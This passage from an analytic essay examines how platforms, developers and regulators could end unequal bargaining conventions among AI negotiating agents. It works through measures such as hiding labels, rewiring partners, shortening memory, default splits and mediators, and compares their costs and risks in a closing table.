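Developers, platforms and regulators can also change the conditions that sustain an unequal convention, so that ending it doesn't depend on users refusing deals. *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, by Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues, starts from three conditions in O'Connor's earlier work: agents have labels, base their demands on those labels, and learn.

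### Hiding labels

A platform can remove the blue and green icons. Suppose the two groups are equally large, agents split equally within their own group, and each agent now combines its memories of both groups. About half the demands a blue agent remembers are 30s from green partners, and the rest are 50s from blue ones. Its best reply is 50, which always succeeds, while 70 would bring only 35 on average. A green agent remembers 70s and 50s in equal numbers, so it still demands 30 at first. But none of its new partners demands 70, so 50 becomes its best reply too once new dealings have replaced a little over a fifth of its memories.

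Popa-Wyatt and colleagues simulated weaker versions of this measure. Fifty blue and fifty red agents could demand 40, 50 or 60 percent, and in most runs blue agents had the better outside option. Equal division became much more common when agents sometimes copied each other's labels. It was also likely when only red agents could change labels, because they adopted the blue label whenever it brought a larger share. When only blue agents could change labels, they learned to distinguish themselves from red agents, and the outcome usually favoured them.

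In another version, agents kept their labels, but the labels were unreliable. With fully reliable labels, more than 70 percent of runs favoured the blue agents and about 20 percent ended in equal division. Equal division became the likely result under most combinations of less reliable labels. Unreliable blue labels reduced inequality the most, because a blue agent that others take for red faces high demands and loses deals.

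Popa-Wyatt and colleagues conclude that modest changes to social markers could weaken inequality without abolishing the social categories. They suggest that this is why some oppressive societies restricted what people could wear. But their simulations started with random demands, so they show that unreliable labels keep unequal conventions from forming. This is weaker evidence that such labels would end an established convention.

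### When agents can guess the group

Hiding icons works less well if agents can infer the group from something else. Suppose each agent guesses its partner's group and makes its mistakes independently. A blue agent's demand of 70 then succeeds only if its partner is green and identifies it as blue. If the groups are equally large, demanding 70 is worthwhile only when guesses are right more than five times in six. Under a 60/40 convention, demanding 60 is worthwhile only when they are right more than ten times in eleven. Unreliable labels therefore end a 60/40 split more easily than a 70/30 split, although the 60/40 split is harder to displace through contact with neighbours.

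The calculation doesn't apply if everyone relies on the same clue, because the clue then becomes the new label. Suppose 90 percent of blue users and 10 percent of green users have agents that run on one developer's model, and other agents can recognise that model. If agents start using the 70/30 convention to favour that model, blue users still average 66 percent in their deals with green users.

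Language models can pick up such clues. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that they could identify another model's family from its reasoning, writing style and expressed preferences, and did best with their own family. Models also negotiate differently. In *PieArena* (2026), rates of lying varied widely between model families, and Grok 4 calculated accurately 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.3 percent for Grok 3.

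A platform could remove the clues in writing style by limiting agents' messages to prices, but the prices may reveal a user's budget. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) added calibrated randomness to agents' offers in 3,000 simulated negotiations. This made an adversary 43 to 50 percent less accurate at inferring private limits, and 90.4 percent of negotiations still succeeded. The study did not test whether the same method hides a user's group.

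Hiding labels also has drawbacks. If users can change their identity freely, dishonest users can escape a bad record. And if the platform deletes group data instead of only hiding it from agents, it can no longer check whether the inequality has ended.

### Changing partners

A platform that decides who meets whom can merge a district that divides 50/50 with one that divides 70/30 in favor of blue agents. Suppose agents then meet partners from both districts at random. If the equal district supplies more than three fifths of the agents, everyone does best by demanding 50. If it supplies less than two sevenths, the unequal convention spreads to everyone. In between, blue agents who demand 70 do best by lowering their demand to 50, and green agents who demand 50 do best by lowering theirs to 30, so the result depends on which side adjusts first.

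Changing the network of partners can also change how quickly agents agree and which convention they adopt. Passaro and colleagues found that sparse networks usually slowed agreement in the naming game. With four partners per agent, populations based on the QwQ model took up to 12.2 times as long to agree as fully mixed ones, but with 16 partners they took at most 1.8 times as long. For two pairs of words, GPT-4o populations on the sparsest network usually settled on the opposite word from fully mixed ones.

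If users choose their own partners, the disadvantaged group may stop working with the advantaged one. In *Discrimination and Collaboration in Science*, Rubin and O’Connor (2018) modelled researchers who each earned 5 from working with a member of their own group. A partnership between groups gave 6 to the majority member and 4 to the minority member. Both researchers had to agree to start a partnership, but either could end it. Minority researchers replaced majority partners whenever they could, until at least 95 percent of all partnerships were within groups.

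Dealing only with one's own group ends the unequal deals but not the convention. When Rubin and O'Connor let demands change along with partners, researchers who had lost all their links to the other group stopped revising their demands towards it, so the unequal demands could return if contact resumed. Avoiding the other group also requires suitable partners within one's own, which green buyers don't have if all the sellers are blue.

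An experiment with people also suggests that free choice of partners preserves differences. Goyal, Hernández and colleagues (2019) studied participants who wanted to coordinate but preferred different actions. When all participants had to interact with each other, they conformed to the majority's preferred action. When they chose their own links, they connected mostly with people who shared their preference, and different actions survived.

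*Promoting Diverse Collaborations*, by Schneider, Rubin and O'Connor, uses the same kind of model to test a reward that a platform could offer for deals between groups. Making these partnerships more valuable increased contact, but it also increased the number of unequal deals, because a small share of a larger total was now worth more to minority members than an equal share within their own group. When the simulation began with some segregation and discrimination, larger rewards also increased the proportion of unequal deals. Schneider and colleagues expect the groups to separate again once the rewards end. Adding more minority members doesn't help either, since newcomers face the same high demands and learn the same replies.

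The size of the bonus matters, though. At 12.5 percent, the proportion of unequal deals fell, because equal deals between groups had become worth more than deals within a group, while unequal deals between groups had not. By the same reasoning, a bonus on deals between groups in the 30/50/70 game should stay below two thirds, which would raise the low share of 30 to 50. For a 60/40 split, the limit is one quarter.

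Users can choose partners only from those they can find, so a platform's recommendations give it much of the control over who partners with whom. Hays, Hu and colleagues use a theoretical model to study how a professional network could reduce inequality between groups through its recommendations. A platform could also use them to keep a disadvantaged group isolated.

### Shortening memory

If agents remember fewer interactions, a few unusual demands are enough to change their replies. The table gives the chance that an agent remembers enough unusual demands to concede, if its partners choose at random 10 percent of the time.

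| Demands remembered | Favoured agent lowers 70 to 50 | Agent at the equal split lowers 50 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 96 |
| 10 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 20 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 7.5 million |

Shortening memory from 20 demands to ten makes the first step out of inequality about 100 times more likely, but it makes the first step out of equality over 1,600 times more likely. With a memory of five, equality loses its advantage. An operator could shorten memories to about ten until agents divide equally and then lengthen them again to protect the new convention.

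Some evidence suggests that short memories help language models agree. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's decentralized networks, where each agent had three neighbours but paths between agents were short, agents that remembered two interactions ended up matching 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for agents that remembered ten. But in clustered networks, agents with short memories took longest to settle. Erasing memory would also erase arrangements such as taking turns, since agents based on GLM-5.3 in *SCARCE* could not build relationships without memory.

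A platform that shortens its shared trading record can't stop developers from keeping their own. In Young's model, if blue users' agents kept private records more than 1.4 times as long as those of green users' agents, the long-run advantage would shift to the split that favours blue agents.

### Encouraging experiments

Developers can make agents try unusual demands more often, but many of these attempts fail. Under a 70/30 convention, if all agents choose at random 10 percent of the time, they lose about 8 percent of the surplus through refused deals and unclaimed shares.

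A short period of experimentation may be enough to end an unequal convention. In Weisbuch's model without labels, only equal division survived when agents chose fairly randomly, with β between about 0.3 and 0.57, and they kept dividing equally when they became more selective again. With β below 0.3, they had no strong preference for any demand. Nobody seems to have tried this on a labelled population that already divides 70/30.

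Green users have little reason to bear the losses from these experiments themselves, so a platform could insure them by giving them 30 points for each refused demand of 50. A green agent would then never earn less by asking for 50 than by asking for 30. In the earlier example with 50 blue agents, the platform would give out 4,500 points for about 150 refusals. Blue users would also lose 70 points for each failed deal. Users could stage refusals to collect the insurance, so the platform would have to check that a real deal was possible.

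### Updates and resets

If a platform and all the developers clear their agents' records at once, equal division should replace the unequal convention, unless the models start with a bias towards one side. A new biased convention could still form later.

Clearing the memory of only one side has almost no effect on the convention. If only the green agents forget, a green agent may demand 50 at first, but after one meeting with a blue agent that demands 70, its best reply to what it remembers is 30. If only the blue agents forget, they demand 50 at first, but the green agents still demand 30, so the blue agents soon return to 70.

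Replacing the model without clearing its records may change little, since Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that different models given the same history nearly always made the same choice. An update therefore needs to specify a behavior, such as demanding 50 regardless of the records, which makes the updated agents temporarily committed.

A single developer may have too few agents to end the convention this way, since more than two sevenths of green users' agents would have to take part. A regulator could require several developers to act together, but a private agreement between them might raise the antitrust problem that firms face when they hold out together. Developers could also use this power to establish an unequal convention, since they can set the target at 70 as easily as at 50.

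### Default splits and mediators

A platform can also change the rules of the bargain, most simply by proposing an equal split by default and letting users override it. If green agents expect blue agents to follow the default, their best reply is to demand 50, and a blue agent that overrides it to demand 70 gets nothing. The default can survive if at most two fifths of blue agents override it. The default is easiest to introduce in a new marketplace, where agents have no records that contradict it.

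Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that the final agreements between language-model agents depended heavily on the opening offers. The agents could work out what their partners valued but rarely used this knowledge to gain an advantage.

Instructions to be fair can also prevent failed deals, especially if both sides receive them. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), agents for autonomous and human-driven vehicles bargained over road space. They agreed in 99.26 percent of cases when both sides had fair instructions, 83.70 percent when only the autonomous side did, 54.81 percent when only the human-driven side did, and 31.85 percent when both had aggressive instructions.

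A mediator can propose a division for each deal, either 50/50 or a coin toss that decides which agent demands 70 and which demands 30. If each agent expects the other to follow the proposal, following it is the best reply, and over many coin tosses both average 50. But agents would have the same reason to follow a mediator that always favoured blue users, so whoever runs it has considerable power.

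The mediator also needs to know the surplus. In the folding bike sale, a mediator that knows both limits proposes $65. If the seller's agent falsely reports a limit of $60 instead of $40, the mediator proposes $75, and the seller gets 70 percent of the real gain. If both agents exaggerate, the reported limits may not overlap, in which case the sale fails.

Oversight by a third party may not be enough if that party can't block a deal. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) describes earlier research in which third-party enforcement only partly reduced unfairness. It argues that training alone can't guarantee fair deals and that the system should enforce limits when agents make each deal.

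### Signals of fairness

Agents might also settle on equal division by sending a signal before they bargain. Popa-Wyatt and colleagues cite a 2002 result by Skyrms in which such signals almost ensured equal division in a population without groups.

In the fractious state, for example, agents average 30. If a few start sending a new signal, demand 50 from anyone else who sends it and treat everybody else as before, they earn 50 with each other and lose nothing in other encounters, so the practice spreads.

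Signals are less promising once a biased convention exists, because a blue agent that already gets 70 from green agents gains nothing by offering them 50. A signal can also become a new label if only one group uses it.

Agents sometimes propose neutral rules themselves. In *SCARCE*, one agent suggested settling ties by the order of task numbers, and another later cited this as an established rule. Such a rule is fair only if the numbers are unrelated to the groups. If blue users joined the marketplace first and got the lowest numbers, the rule would favour them every time.

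### What counts as an equal split

Two identical players in the plain demand game can agree on what an equal split is, but "split equally" can have several meanings when players differ in their outside options, contributions or needs.

For the folding bike, the equal price is $75 if the agents count the seller's other offer of $60, and $65 if they don't. If there is no other offer but the seller has paid $10 to repair the bike for the sale, repaying that cost first gives a price of $70. Two agents can therefore each ask for what they consider half and still fail to make a deal. Users also have an incentive to choose the definition of "half" that benefits them, and a market could count blue sellers' other offers but ignore green sellers' offers.

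Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied this problem with a game in which two players have to choose the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each, and they get nothing if they choose differently. Three common fairness norms recommend different solutions:

| Norm | Recommendation | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
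| Largest total | First option | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player | Second option | 2 and 2 |
| Largest product (Nash) | Fair coin toss between the two | 3 and 1.5 on average |

When agents were trained separately and then paired in this game and in a more complex one, cooperation declined slightly if both followed the same norm and sharply if they followed different ones. In the more complex game, an agent sometimes punished its partner because it mistook the partner's different norm for cheating.

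Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable norms and let it switch to its partner's norm if that norm was in the set. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no norm in common. But flexible agents were easy to exploit, because an agent that accepts two norms will follow whichever one a stubborn partner insists on. If blue users' agents accept only the norm that favours them and green users' agents accept any reasonable norm, flexibility again produces unequal shares.

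Two agents who divide everything in half may both get less than they could from another division. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives an example with two goods and 100 units of each. One agent values each unit of the first good at 2 and each unit of the second at 1, while the other agent's values are the reverse. Halving both goods gives each agent a total value of 150, but if each takes all of the good it values more, both get 200.

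In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language model agents that shared resources for different projects asked for identical amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds. A different division would have produced a better result in nearly half of those rounds. A default rule should therefore divide the gain from the whole deal, which requires agents to reveal what they need.

### Comparing the measures

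The entries below are rough judgements because no one appears to have published a test of these measures on AI agents that already follow a biased convention.

| Measure | Who can take it | Speed | Main cost | Reversibility | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide labels | Platform | Fast if no clues remain | Records of partners become less useful | Easy | Moderate: users can escape bad records |
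| Change partners | Platform; users in part | Varies with the network | Less suitable matches | Links are easy to restore, but inequality may have spread | High: a platform can isolate a group |
| Shorten memory | Platform for shared records, developers for private ones | Gradual | Agents forget useful relationships | Easy if backups exist | Moderate: users with private records gain |
| Encourage experiments | Developers and users; platform can insure them | Gradual | Failed deals | Easy | Moderate: users can stage refusals |
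| Reset all records | Platform and developers together | Immediate | Loss of useful history | Hard without backups | Moderate: a one-sided reset can erase a group's good record |
| Update models with a target | Developers; regulator can require it | Fast if enough agents take part | Failed deals with other developers' agents | Easy to withdraw, but agents may have learned new habits | High: the target can favour one group |
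| Set a default split | Platform or regulator | Fast in a new market | Waste when needs differ | Easy | High: whoever sets the default defines fairness |
| Use a mediator | Platform or independent body | Fast if both sides follow it | Loss of privacy | Easy | High: the mediator can favour a side, and users can lie |
| Add fairness signals | Developers and platform | Slow once one side gets 70 | Low | Easy | Moderate: a signal can become a label |
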